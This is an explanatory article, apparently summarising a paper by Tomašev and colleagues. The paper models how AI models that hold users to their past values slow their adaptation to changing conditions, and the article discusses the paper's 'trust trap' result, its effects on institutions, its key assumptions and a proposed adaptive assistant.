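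*E* − *V* = (*v*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*)

With the paper's default values of 0.002 for *v* and 0.05 for *w*, the results are as follows.

| Assistant's influence, *α* | Speed of updating, *λ* | User's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

Tomašev and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, any increase in the assistant's influence leaves people worse off. Users don't notice, because they decide whether to rely on the assistant by how closely its profile matches their own values. When *λ* is 0.1, the gap between the two is only 0.02 however strong the assistant's influence, and the model's formula for use gives a 99.8 per cent chance that a user relies on it. The researchers call this a trust trap, in which the user and her assistant agree with each other while both fall behind.

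They also simulated a sudden change in conditions. When the assistant's influence was 0.1, people adjusted fairly quickly, but when it was 0.5, they were still far behind when the run ended 120 steps later. The researchers describe these people as trapped, but their analysis shows that the gap would eventually close after a single change. With the default settings, the slowest-closing part of the gap halves about every 14 steps without an assistant, every 32 steps with an influence of 0.1 and every 89 steps with 0.5.

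The lag could affect society as a whole if institutions respond to what people value. In an extended version of the model, conditions are partly driven from outside and partly drawn towards people's average values. If this pull and people's own learning both have a strength of 0.05, and *λ* is 0.1, norms and institutions change half as fast as the outside pressure when there are no assistants. They change a third as fast as the outside pressure when assistants have an influence of 0.1, and a seventh as fast when the influence is 0.5.

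### The assumptions behind the lag

The main result depends on the researchers' definition of "alignment strength" (*α*) as how strongly the assistant pulls a user towards its record of her past values. They acknowledge that this use of the term may not be standard. An assistant could carry out her requests faithfully without influencing her values, in which case *α* would be zero and her lag would be the same as without an assistant. The researchers cite experiments in which chatbots changed people's opinions. These are some evidence that the pull could be real, but persuading someone of a new view is different from holding her to an old one.

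Three other assumptions also matter.

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| The assistant's profile is an average of past values and updates slowly | At an influence of 0.5, raising *λ* from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 0.24 to 0.08 |
| The assistant does not help users understand new conditions | At an influence of 0.1, doubling the speed at which users learn cuts the lag from 0.08 to 0.04, the same as without an assistant |
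| Users benefit by moving towards *E* | The lag may protect them |

The researchers recognise that the last assumption is a serious limitation, because conditions can reward values that people should resist. If a government began to favour those who informed on their neighbours, *E* would move towards informing, and someone who refused would count as badly adapted in the model. If an assistant held users to their earlier values, the resulting lag would then benefit them and their neighbours, even though the equations and the lag itself would be the same.

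Replacing the user's past values with a fixed set of principles chosen by the developer creates a different problem, because it can draw groups away from the values that suit their circumstances. In the paper's example, two groups' circumstances suit opposite values, +1 and −1, and an assistant draws both groups towards a neutral point between them. If this pull is as strong as people's own learning, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5, even if they never meet. An assistant that tracked each user's current values perfectly would preserve the difference, but it would also adopt any harmful norm the user picked up from her group.

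Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that influences a user less, and updates its profile of her faster, when her values have fallen behind her circumstances. In their simulations, this lets people adjust after a sudden change. But the assistant would have to measure the distance between *V* and *E*, which requires knowing which values suit the new conditions. The researchers accept that in practice it would have to rely on indirect signals. If it relied on success or social approval, it would weaken its influence on the person who refused to inform just when her old values were protecting her neighbours.
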